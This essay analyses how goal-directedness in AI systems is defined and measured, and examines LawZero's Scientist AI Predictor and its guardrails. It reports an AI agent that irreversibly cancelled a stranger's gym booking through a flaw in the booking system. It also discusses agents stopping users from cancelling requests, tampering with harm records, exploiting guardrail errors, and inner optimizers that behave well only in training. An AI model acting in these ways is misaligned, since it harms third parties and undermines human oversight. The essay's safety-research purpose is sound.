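*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. In the paper's main example, a mouse on ice chooses to move left or right and slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the mouse learns that it now slips three times in four, it should choose left. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it values the position only as a means of getting the cheese.

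Whether a system counts as pursuing a goal can depend on whether we include the process that made it. A thermostat does not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, and they treat a learned policy and its training the same way. LeCun's planner counts as an agent without its training, because its next search uses whatever the world model has learned about the change.

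Whether the weather forecaster counts as pursuing a goal depends on which variables the researchers include. If they include only the weather and the forecast, the forecast affects nothing, so there is no agent. If they add the training score, the forecaster and its training together form an agent whose goal is a good score, because reversing the scoring rule would reverse the forecasts. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on this choice. Kégl's remark that predictions always have goals is correct if the score is included, but that goal gives the forecaster no incentive to change the weather, which its forecasts cannot affect.

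The bank forecaster can affect what it predicts. If developers trained it on its errors after publication and customers then started ignoring forecasts, retraining would move its forecast from 99% to 5%. It is therefore an agent, and its score gives it an incentive to influence the bank. Kenton and colleagues give a similar example, in which a critic network predicts the reward for each action and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only goal is accuracy, but it counts as an agent because its predictions affect the actor's choice and therefore the reward.

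This test can't by itself show that a forecaster is steering events. Suppose customers become so nervous that any forecast causes a run on the bank. An honest forecaster that had been publishing 5% would also switch to 99%, because no other forecast would be accurate. Accurate forecasters have to account for the effects of their forecasts, whether or not they aim for a particular outcome.

**Predicting behaviour from a goal.** MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this yes-or-no answer with a score. They object that Kenton and colleagues' method can give different answers for what is essentially the same model, depending on which variables researchers label as mechanisms. Their own measure follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour:

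```
score  =  average log-probability of the system's choices, if it pursues the goal
          −  average log-probability of the same choices, if it chooses at random
```

The measure allows for imperfect agents by predicting their choices with the exponential rule from the planning example, using the temperature that fits best. In one example, cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can smell it goes the right way 80% of the time. The two averages are −0.50 and −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

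The same calculation applies to a weather forecaster that predicts "rain" or "dry" in a town where it rains half the time. If it is right on 80% of days, it scores 0.19 for the goal of being right. It scores zero for the goal of making it rain because it cannot influence the weather, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for something it cannot influence. This difference in scores is the clearest formal support for Bengio's distinction between pursuing an accurate answer and pursuing a particular outcome.

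At a temperature of 1, the planner choosing among plans with costs of 1, 2 and 5 scores 0.45 for pursuing low cost. At a temperature near zero, it scores 1.10, the maximum for three options.

A forecaster that always publishes a 99% chance of a bank failing scores 0.69 for the goal of ruining the bank. One that always publishes 5% gets the same score, because the measure treats reliably preventing an outcome the same as reliably achieving it. Either forecaster could be following a fixed rule for choosing between two accurate answers, so the score does not show that the forecaster cares about the bank.

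In *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence as the three pillars of agency. They expect that removing any one of them would greatly reduce the risk. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine meets this definition because it prefers winning. A classifier trained in the standard way, to give high probability to what actually happened, has no such preference, but they think a classifier that gives double weight to one class does.

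If the true chance of rain is 40%, a classifier that gives double weight to rainy days learns to report 57%. The weighting biases its report but gives it no incentive to make it rain. Fornasiere and colleagues' example therefore combines two faults, a biased report and a preference about the world. A biased report can do harm, for instance if a farmer acts on it, but the bias does not lead a system to protect itself.

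Whether a system has a preference under this definition also depends on how people use it. A network that estimates each chess move's chance of winning has none, but one line of code that plays the highest-rated move turns it into a chess engine. Similarly, Fornasiere and colleagues say that a model of human text is not goal-directed relative to its training data, but that developers can easily make it so with a scaffold or further training.

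By their definition, the weather forecaster has little agency, because it has no preference and can only publish a number. The planner has a preference by design. The bank forecaster also only publishes a number, but people move their money in response, so it has greater affordances than it appears to. Whether it has a preference depends on why it chooses one of the two accurate forecasts over the other.

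| System | Would it adapt if its effects changed? (Kenton and colleagues) | Score for influencing the outcome (MacDermott and colleagues) | Preference about the outcome (Fornasiere and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecaster | No, unless the training score is included | 0 | None |
| Planner with three plans | Yes | 0.45 to 1.10 | Low cost |
| Bank forecaster | Yes, if trained on its errors after publication | 0.69 | Depends on how it chooses between accurate forecasts |

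LeCun's claim holds for all three systems if a training score counts as an objective. But an objective gives a system a reason to act on the world only if two conditions hold: the system's outputs can affect what the objective measures, and something selects those outputs for their effects. The planner meets both conditions, and the weather forecaster fails the first. The bank forecaster meets the first, and whether it meets the second depends on its training. A general-purpose predictor that many people consult would often meet the first condition too, so Bengio designs the Predictor's training to rule out the second.

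### Detecting a goal nobody specified

Bengio and colleagues suggest that intention can be recognized statistically, when behaviour reliably produces an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never reach. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is consistent with this. In their grid-world experiment, an agent's score for its true goal halved when the target grew from one square to four, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent was deliberately pursuing it. A single choice between two bank forecasts is also weak evidence, since a coin toss would match it half the time. Twenty such choices that all served the same outcome could score up to 13.9 on this measure, and random choices would match all twenty about once in a million attempts.

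To use the measure, however, researchers must first decide which outcomes to consider. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system may score low because researchers failed to include the outcome it is aiming for. Conversely, any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score for the goal of producing its own outputs, so they do not recommend scoring a language model on its text. The score also covers only the situations in which researchers observed the system, so it could miss a hidden goal that affects behavior only in other situations. They think that working out the algorithm inside a network could avoid some of these problems, but that this research is still at an early stage.

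## How the Scientist AI predictor is meant to stay free of goals

The design that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 targets both sources of implicit agency that Bengio identifies. It rewrites the training data to address imitation, and it restricts what training may select for to address rewards for outcomes. They then argue that such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident.

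### From text to facts and reports

The Predictor can learn from much the same text as a language model, but a program first has to convert the text into true statements, a step Bengio's team calls contextualization. The program records something as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of code that has actually run, or a proven result. It records everything else as a communication act, which states that a particular source said something at a particular time and place.

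| Original text | Record in the dataset | Question left for the Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| A weather station's reading of 13 °C | The temperature was 13 °C | None |
| "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" | The Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025 | Is the Earth accelerating upward? |
| "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" | None, since a greeting is neither true nor false |
| "Ignore previous instructions" | A web page contained these words | Why did somebody write them? |

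Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on that text would tend to repeat the claim, whereas the Predictor would learn only that many people make it. Similarly, the Predictor treats a story about a computer that lies to avoid being switched off as evidence about the story's author. It still has to model lying, because it must predict what people and machines will do. But when a question is put in factual form, the Predictor answers it about the world rather than predicting what somebody would write next.

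The line between factual statements and communication acts is not always clear. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but Bengio's recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) counts claims in scientific papers as communication acts. When in doubt, the program is supposed to record a claim as a communication act. This is safer because the program treats anything recorded as fact as certain, so no later evidence can overturn a false claim recorded that way, whereas recording a true claim as a communication act only loses some information.

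### Estimating what is true

Suppose a company announces that its new drug works. The Predictor had given the drug a 10% chance of working. It estimates that 95% of companies with a working drug would announce this, and so would 60% of companies with a useless one. By Bayes' rule, the announcement raises the probability to only 15%. Then an independent hospital, which reports success for 80% of working drugs and 10% of useless ones, says the drug works. The probability rises to 58%. A thousand copies of the company's announcement would barely change the probability, because a single cause explains them all.

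The training target applies this reasoning to every statement the Predictor might have to judge:

```
Q(y | x)  ≈  P_n(y | x)  =  P_0(y | x, D_n)
```

Q is the Predictor's answer, y is the statement, x is the context, and D_n is a fixed dataset of n records. P_0 is the prior, which should favour simpler accounts of how the world works, and P_n is the posterior. The training score, where lower is better, must be zero for a Predictor that matches the posterior exactly and positive for any other. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because the prior and the data determine its answers, regardless of the effects those answers have. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor.

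Outside science and mathematics, most records are communication acts, so the Predictor has few confirmed facts to learn from. A second network, the Explainer, is meant to fill this gap by proposing hidden causes for each record. If the record reports a claim, one of these causes must be that the claim is true. For the company's announcement, the Explainer might propose that the drug works and that the company needs to reassure its investors. The Predictor gives each cause a probability, and training adjusts that probability according to how well the cause explains the record.

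The Explainer can also help answer people's questions, such as whether the drug will be off the market within a year. It suggests first considering whether the drug works. If the Predictor gives a 5% chance of withdrawal for a working drug and 40% for a useless one, the answer is 0.58 × 5% + 0.42 × 40%, or about 20%. People can read the intermediate statement and its probability.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the network that assigns the probabilities has to be neutral, since it can reject a misleading argument. That would be true if its probabilities were perfectly coherent, because every choice of intermediate statements would then lead to the same answer. But a trained network's probabilities are only roughly coherent, so a biased choice of intermediate statements could change the answer.

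The statements must also keep their ordinary meaning. When a listener asked Bengio which part of the plan might be hardest, he said the meaning of a hidden cause might drift, and he could not completely rule this out. If "this action is harmful" came to mean "people would call this action harmful", the Predictor would miss harms that people overlook. The 2026 paper proposes tests for this drift, such as checking that the probability stays the same when researchers paraphrase or translate a statement.

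### Training without a stake in the outcome

Developers must fix the dataset before training begins. Training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that no part of it may reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the real or predicted effects of its answers. The same rule applies when developers choose between saved versions of the network, so they must choose using only the fixed data. They may record later events and train a new Predictor on the larger dataset, but they must treat those events as ordinary evidence.

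For example, Bengio said a system trained to reduce its future errors could otherwise gain by giving biased answers that persuade engineers to provide it with more computing power.

Companies may find it hard to follow the rule against selecting a Predictor for the consequences of its forecasts. A company would break this rule if it tried several Predictors with customers and kept the one whose forecasts led to the best results, however carefully it had trained each of them.

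The paper also expresses the rule as a symmetry. If heads and tails were swapped in every future coin toss, the past would stay the same, and the prior would assign the swapped future the same probability as the original. Training must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. A reward for making heads come up would break the symmetry, because it would favour one Predictor over the other.

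In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and publishing a 70% chance of a rise makes a rise 70% likely. A perfectly symmetrical Predictor that publishes 70% when the number is at −3 must publish 30% when it is at 3. Such a Predictor cannot steer the number to 5 from anywhere, because it would have to push upwards at both points. But symmetry does not prevent it from steering the number to zero, because pushing towards zero from both sides is symmetrical.

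Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also require the symmetry only in the training process, because an unfinished network will almost certainly make lopsided errors. Testing a Predictor's behaviour could hardly confirm that its training met this condition, so outsiders would have to inspect the training itself.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

The bank forecaster, whose warnings could start a run on the bank, shows how the design handles self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose customers panic if the published risk of failure reaches 20%. The bank fails 99% of the time if they panic and 5% of the time if they don't.

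| Published risk | Chance of failure after publication | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Yes |
| 10% | 5% | No |
| 50% | 99% | No |
| 99% | 99% | Yes |

In this design, the Predictor only estimates the middle column. It treats publication as an intervention, an event imposed from outside, and answers the question "How likely is the bank to fail if the system publishes this number?" Each row has one correct answer, so training has no reason to prefer the first row to the last. A number q is consistent with its own effects if

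```
q  =  Q(bank fails | the system publishes q)
```

Both 5% and 99% pass this test. The scaffold then chooses between them by a rule that people can audit. If the rule is to pick the forecast with less predicted harm, for example, it would publish 5%. This is an improvement, because developers who selected forecasters by their errors after publication would favour 99%. The system still influences the customers through its choice of forecast, but that choice follows a written rule.

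Some cases have no consistent answer. Suppose the government rescues the bank if the published risk of failure is 20% or more, and the bank then fails only 1% of the time. If the published risk is lower, the bank fails 60% of the time. No published number matches the risk that results from publishing it. The paper lets the scaffold choose the number with the smallest mismatch, which is 20%, even though the risk after publication is 1%.

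The method also depends on answering "what if" questions well, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The dataset ends before the Predictor goes into use, so it has no examples of customers responding to that Predictor's forecasts. The 2026 paper suggests adding small artificial cases in which forecasts affect results, but people may react differently to a system they have come to trust.

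### The safety theorem

Real training never reaches the exact posterior, so some Predictors that come close to it might still be dangerous. Designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a limit on how much its log-odds may rise. A Predictor is dangerous if the system exceeds that limit by answering questions behind a guardrail, compared with answering nothing. For example, if the limit is 0.1 and the chance of harm is 1% when the system answers nothing, any Predictor that raises the chance above about 1.1% is dangerous.

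The next step is to sort all possible Predictors into bands by training score, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. The theorem says that at any point in training,

```
chance of a dangerous Predictor  ≤  C_bad × R_shell
```

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the share in any one band. The numbers in this table are invented.

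| R_shell | C_bad | Upper limit on the chance of a dangerous Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in a trillion | 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10% |

The proof takes only a few lines. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous within every band, then at most one in a billion is dangerous overall, whichever bands training visits. The theorem does not show that C_bad or R_shell is small. The safety argument needs several assumptions:

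1. The data contain enough information about the relevant hazards, and nobody has chosen the data or the prior to steer the system towards harm.
2. A system that used the exact posterior would itself be safe over a whole series of answers. Many small risks, each acceptable alone, could otherwise add up.
3. The harm requires many coordinated errors or some very large ones, so an ordinary mistake could not cause it.
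4. Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band.
5. Training does not concentrate on the dangerous Predictors within a band.

The last assumption matters most, because training can find things that are too rare to find by chance. Bengio gave the example of the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, random play wins with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Go programs still win, because their training rewards winning. Bengio argues that if training doesn't reward causing harm, nothing guides it towards the rare Predictors that would cause harm.

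Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result for readers who reject the fifth assumption. As computing power grows without limit, the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. This result does not require a small C_bad, but it does not show that the unfinished Predictors people would actually use are safe.

### How rare the dangerous cases are

The paper's example is a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 users through 100 critical replies each, the Predictor would have to approve 10,000 harmful replies. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

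An appendix makes a geometric version of the argument. Suppose a Predictor's answers can be wrong in a million independent directions, and only 100 of them matter for some harm. If the error is spread at random, those 100 directions contain on average 0.01% of the total squared error. The appendix's formula puts the chance that they contain 1% or more below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰. For a general band, the limit on the share of dangerous Predictors is

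```
exp( K + K_start + log N − d × Ψ )
```

Here d is the number of directions, and Ψ measures how unlikely the harmful pattern is per direction. N is the number of different patterns that would cause the harm. K_start allows for random starting weights that favour dangerous Predictors, and K allows for training that favours them. If d × Ψ is 100, the limit is about 10⁻³⁵ when the other terms add up to 20, but the formula gives no protection when they add up to 100.

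But one fault can cause thousands of errors. Suppose the Predictor has learned to treat a slow worsening of mood as normal. It might then approve all 10,000 harmful replies, and the probability of all those errors together would be the probability of that one fault, perhaps one in a thousand. Networks learn general rules that apply to many cases, so a shared fault is more likely than 10,000 separate ones. According to the appendix, harmful errors may no longer be rare if they hardly affect the training score, but it does not show that this condition is unusual.

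Experiments could more easily refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare than confirm it. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors, since finding many would show that R_shell is large. Finding none among a million samples would be weak evidence for a claimed rate of one in a trillion. Randomly initialized networks almost never score well, so researchers cannot sample the bands that contain useful Predictors just by initializing networks at random. Researchers could also test whether signals available to the training process, such as gradients, help identify dangerous Predictors. If they do, C_bad may be large.

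### Objections and replies

An inner optimizer could be the shared cause of many coordinated errors. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed systems are more general than collections of rules. A commenter replied that developers normally fit predictors to past observations, rather than putting an agent in a box and asking it to make its forecasts come true. Both points have some force. The chess and Sokoban networks learned to plan because planning improved their scores, and a Predictor might learn to plan because that helps it predict people who plan. But it doesn't need to share a person's goal to predict what they will do.

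Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimizer would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to make a coordinated pattern of errors, which would be rare and would worsen the training score. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long deception harder. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026), the press release for the paper, also stresses that training penalizes such errors. But the penalty could be tiny. Suppose safety questions make up 1% of the training weight, and the questions that matter for one harmful plan make up a millionth of that 1%. Even completely wrong answers to all of them would raise the average squared error by only 0.00000001. The reply therefore depends mainly on the fifth assumption, that training does not favour inner optimizers.

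**Beliefs that cannot be put into words.** A network may contain information that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the problem of getting it out "eliciting latent knowledge". The Predictor's design helps because the Explainer's statements are used to calculate the answer, whereas a language model's written reasoning may not affect its answer. But the network still computes each statement's probability in a way people cannot read. According to the paper, the problem is only partly solved.

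Bengio argues that a partial solution is enough for safety. Given enough data and computing power, the Predictor's confident answers should be reliable, even if it sometimes answers "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth. A guardrail can then block any action whose safety is unknown. When an event is uncertain, people can ask a question that has a definite answer, such as whether the posterior probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95. The guarantee covers only the questions that people typically ask. The paper admits that a few unusual questions may still receive overconfident answers, and a new kind of danger is likely to raise unusual questions.

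Exact Bayesian reasoning over all these statements is far beyond any computer. The paper argues that approximation errors do not give the Predictor a reason to steer events, and that a scaffold can allow for them with a safety margin. If the limit on risk is 5% and the Predictor may be wrong by two percentage points, the scaffold should accept only risk estimates below 3%. The first claim is sound, because inaccuracy alone does not give a system a goal. But setting the margin requires knowing how far the Predictor's estimates are from a posterior that nobody can compute, and the paper leaves measuring that error to future work.

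Outside critics have also questioned whether a system that never acts can learn what causes what. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 version of the proposal, points out that correlations alone cannot identify causes. A commenter replied that some helpful assumptions are easy to make, such as that causes generally come before effects. The 2026 paper also makes this assumption. The dataset can also include experiments that people have already done, so the Predictor can learn from actions without acting itself. But somebody else must choose the next experiment, and systems that are free to explore may learn faster, as the post claims.

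### What exists so far

Most of the design exists only as a list of conditions that a future system must meet.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Contextualization | Requirements and examples, but no finished algorithm |
| Training score | The paper states the properties it must have, but does not show that a working version has them |
| Explainer | A definition and a rule about which causes it must propose |
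| Safety theorem | Proved, given its assumptions |
| Values of C_bad and R_shell | Unknown for any real system |
| Trained Predictor | None published |

In late November 2026, LawZero's list of publications, *Research*, included only one experiment, which did not test the Scientist AI. Researchers disturbed the internal numbers of existing language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the models processed a particular sentence. The models could often identify the sentence perfectly. Developers use one of these disturbances during training, so a model might be able to tell whether it is being trained. An inner optimizer that behaved well only in training would need this ability.

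According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), LawZero plans to train small models from scratch with the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune existing open models to behave more like the Predictor. Fine-tuning would show sooner whether honesty improves without a loss of ability, but the mathematical guarantees would not apply, because those models have already learned to imitate people.

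A Predictor as large as the leading models would cost billions of dollars to train, but LawZero had raised about $35 million by the spring. 80,000 Hours also reports that critics worry the design will arrive too late to matter. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components. *How to keep AI in check?*, a November article in the Canadian publication Be Giant, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

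## What happens when a predictor is used to choose actions

Bengio's Predictor only gives probabilities, but a short program can use them to choose actions. Bengio intends people to write such programs. He told 80,000 Hours that the Predictor would first serve as a guardrail around other companies' AI agents. The next step would be an agent built from the Predictor itself.

### A guardrail with five candidate actions

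Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an incident of the kind such a guardrail would have to block. An Australian man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the first person on the list. The man immediately told it to undo this, but it could not restore the reservation.

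In Lu and Bengio's design, the scaffold proposes actions and the Predictor estimates their benefits, their harms and how uncertain those estimates are. A simple version for the gym would work like this:

1. The scaffold collects candidate actions, perhaps from another AI model.
2. It asks the Predictor how likely each one is to harm somebody.
3. It discards every candidate with a risk of 1% or more.
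4. It asks how likely each remaining candidate is to get the man into the class, and carries out the best one.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate action | Chance of getting into the class | Chance of harming somebody | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 30% | 0.1% | Permitted |
| Ask the gym to add a place | 40% | 0.2% | Permitted |
| Offer to swap classes with somebody ahead | 50% | 0.6% | Chosen |
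| Cancel the first person's reservation | 60% | 99% | Discarded |
| Tell everyone ahead that the class is off | 90% | 98% | Discarded |

If no candidate passes, the scaffold can revise its plan, ask a person or fall back on a safe action.

The fourth step is inference-time optimization, even though the Predictor has no preference among these five actions. The scaffold acts as a planner because it searches for the action that scores best on a stated objective, within a limit on the probability of harm. If the man might call off the request, stopping him from reaching the agent would raise the chance of success, so the scaffold has an incentive to choose an action that does this. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that asking their system for action plans could bring back instrumental goals, even without a reward function. The guardrail can block such plans only if its definition of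 harm includes loss of human control.

The choice also depends heavily on which risks the Predictor gets wrong. If it estimated the risk of the false message at 0.5% instead of 98%, the scaffold would send the message, because no other action is as likely to succeed. Estimating the risk of waiting at zero would not change the choice.

### A thousand harmful candidates

Suppose a scaffold considers 10,000 candidates, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the Predictor misses the harm in 1% of those. On average, ten harmful candidates get through. The chance that none does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000.

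Whether the scaffold then picks a harmful candidate depends on how useful the candidates are. The table's figures hold if the guardrail permits all 9,000 harmless candidates, its misses are independent of one another, and usefulness follows a bell curve among both the harmful and the harmless candidates.

| Usefulness of harmful candidates | Harmful choice without the guardrail | Harmful choice with it |
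|---|---|---|
| Same as harmless ones on average | 10% | 0.1% |
| Two standard deviations higher on average | More than 99% | About 32% |
| Always higher | 100% | Almost 100% |

In the second row, a guardrail that catches 99% of harmful candidates makes a harmful choice only about three times less likely. Harmful actions are often more useful for a narrow goal, since they include all the ways of succeeding at somebody else's expense. The problem is worst when the task has no good honest solution.

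Considering fewer candidates is an easy safeguard. If each harmful candidate has an independent 1% chance of passing a check, then with ten candidates, one of them harmful, the chance of a harmful choice is at most 1%. But an agent that may submit a new proposal after every refusal is also searching. If it makes 100 harmful proposals, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

A real network's errors would not be independent, since one fault can cause many of them, so the average rate of missed harm is a poor guide to what a search will find.

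### The 2024 bound on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) analyzed this kind of probabilistic guardrail mathematically in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They asked how to limit the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. A majority vote could ignore that person, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk is never lower than that person's.

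Most sets of theories include some absurd ones, so the guardrail has to balance how pessimistic a theory is against how plausible it is. Suppose three theories remain after we account for the data.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 2% |
| C | 2% | 60% |

The weighted average risk is 1.45%, which looks fairly safe, but if C is true the action does harm 60% of the time. The paper's guardrail ranks the theories by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α at 5%, the guardrail drops C and estimates the risk at 2%. With α at 1%, it keeps C and estimates 60%. The theorem is

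```
true chance of harm  ≤  highest chance of harm under any theory kept
```

This holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If that prior is one in a million, 99% confidence requires α to be below one in 100 million. The guardrail then has to take into account extremely improbable theories, and with so many included, at least one may well predict disaster for almost any action. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem.

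They also prove a simpler result for independent observations drawn from one fixed source. After enough data, the guardrail can rely on the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm (C in the example). But they do not establish how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next.

Both results assume that the true theory is among those considered and that the program can calculate the posterior exactly. Developers do not have to write down a formula for harm, but they need data about it, and "harm happened" and "somebody recorded harm" fit the data equally well until the recording fails. An agent might then tamper with the records. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories, so it can block the first act of tampering as long as tampering is harmful under the true theory.

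Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The agent had to learn which levers paid well, but any single reward above a set threshold made the machine explode and ended the game. The best-paying levers were therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and the team ran 10,000 games with different limits on the estimated risk per turn.

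| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Almost no explosions under strict limits, many under a 10% limit |
| Averages over all theories | No explosions under strict limits, frequent ones under looser limits |
| Cautious, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because it rejected almost everything |
| Cautious, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
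| Cautious, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, because it rarely rejected anything |

The experiment shows that a program can calculate the bound in a tiny world with only 1,024 possible machine settings. It gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious guardrail to simple averaging. Risk also builds up over a game, as it did over the delivery robot's repeated trips. Even if every estimate is correct, 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk of explosion lead to at least one explosion 93% of the time.

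### How the guardrail changed

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues also accounted for uncertainty about what a safety rule means. Their guardrail estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading of the rule. At the gym, "don't harm other members" might cover only injuries, or also losing a place. The guardrail would block the cancellation because it violates the second reading, even if nobody has decided which reading is right.

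They also want the guardrail to reject questions that start from a nearly impossible premise, such as a plan that meets two contradictory goals. The predictor's answer is a conditional probability, which is the probability that the premise and the outcome both occur divided by the probability of the premise. When the premise is nearly impossible, both numbers are tiny, so a tiny error in either can ruin the answer. If the premise has a probability of one in a billion and the correct answer is 10%, overestimating the numerator by half a billionth raises the answer to 60%. A search for good plans could exploit such errors.

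In the July 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues measure the harm an answer adds by comparing the predicted chance of harm if the system releases the answer with the chance if it says nothing. They measure the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of dying whatever the system says. An absolute limit of 1% would block every answer about that patient. Under the new rule, an answer that raises the risk to 10.5% adds about 0.05 to the log-odds, so a limit of 0.1 would allow it.

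Small increases can still accumulate. If 100 answers each added 0.09 to the log-odds of the same harm, a risk of 1% would rise to about 99%, even though every answer had passed the check. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total budget among the answers. With a budget of 0.1 for 100 answers, each could add only 0.001, and the Predictor would have to estimate risks very precisely to enforce that limit.

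The rule also works only if saying nothing is safe. This suits a system that answers questions, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a patient may cause harm. Bengio and colleagues say an agent's guardrail needs a cautious default action instead.

The safety theorem concerns how rarely training produces a dangerous Predictor and does not cover agents built on top of one. The argument relies on the assumption that serious harm requires many coordinated errors, but a scaffold that searches through thousands of actions can coordinate these errors by repeatedly picking actions whose harm the Predictor happens to underestimate. A Predictor with no hidden goals could therefore still approve a harmful series of actions.

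The definition of harm is also subject to optimization. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimization would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They argue that theirs can be imperfect because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it. But a scaffold that searches for the most useful permitted action will tend to find harmful actions that the definition leaves out. If the definition covered only injury and financial loss, the guardrail would allow the scaffold to cancel a stranger's gym reservation.

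### Bengio's answer to the exploitation problem

Bengio himself described this danger in the interview with 80,000 Hours. A clever agent trained separately from its guardrail could learn which proposals the guardrail wrongly accepts, much as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training. He called the fully adversarial case hopeless because no guardrail is perfect.

His first remedy is for the system to estimate how reliable each of its answers is and to reject an action when the estimate of harm is unreliable. In the middle row of the earlier table, a check that caught nine out of ten missed harms would lower the chance of a harmful choice from 32% to about 4%. The check would miss the errors the Predictor made confidently, and a larger search would find more of them.

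His second remedy is to train the agent and the guardrail together as one network that both chooses actions and estimates how likely they are to do harm. Developers could then keep the agent from optimizing hard when the guardrail is uncertain. This avoids a contest between two separately trained systems. However, according to the July paper, training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the selection for consequences that the design is meant to exclude. A shared network would therefore have to learn to choose actions using the Predictor's estimates, without being rewarded for the results of those actions.

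Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics guarantees that the agent, too, has an extremely small chance of achieving a difficult and harmful goal of its own accord. The July paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

### The two designs side by side

Once the Predictor has a scaffold that acts, it does much the same job as the world model in LeCun's planner.

| | LeCun's planner | Bengio's Predictor with a scaffold |
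|---|---|---|
| Who proposes actions | A search procedure that keeps adjusting its plans to lower the cost | The scaffold, or another AI model |
| What the program scores | The total cost of the predicted states | The probability that an action achieves the user's goal |
| What the guardrail measures | A cost calculated from learned numbers that represent each predicted state | The probability of a harm described in ordinary language |
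| What happens under uncertainty | The planner minimizes the average or the worst-case cost | The scaffold rejects the action, asks a person or uses a safe default |
| Parts trained on outcomes | The critic learns from recorded costs; the world model learns only to predict | None in the Predictor; an outside model that proposes actions may be |

The difference in the first row affects how easily each system's search lands on prediction errors. LeCun's planner can follow gradients through its own world model, which lead it towards states whose cost the model underestimates. A scaffold with a fixed list of candidates runs into an error only if an affected action is already on the list. The scaffold loses this advantage if it uses the Predictor's answers to improve its candidates over repeated rounds.

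Measuring harm in ordinary language should cover more cases than writing a separate cost term for each one. The delivery robot had no cost term for cats, but a Predictor used to estimate whether a plan will hurt a person or an animal could count harm to the cat. The estimate would be only as good as the Predictor's model of the scene, and somebody would still have to specify that harm to animals counts.

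LeCun's design has stronger evidence for physical control. His colleagues' planners have moved real objects with robot arms, while nobody has published a trained Predictor. A Predictor may also be too slow to steer an arm, because it has to answer several questions about every candidate action. Developers could combine the designs by having a planner propose movements and a Predictor check the riskier ones before the robot carries them out.

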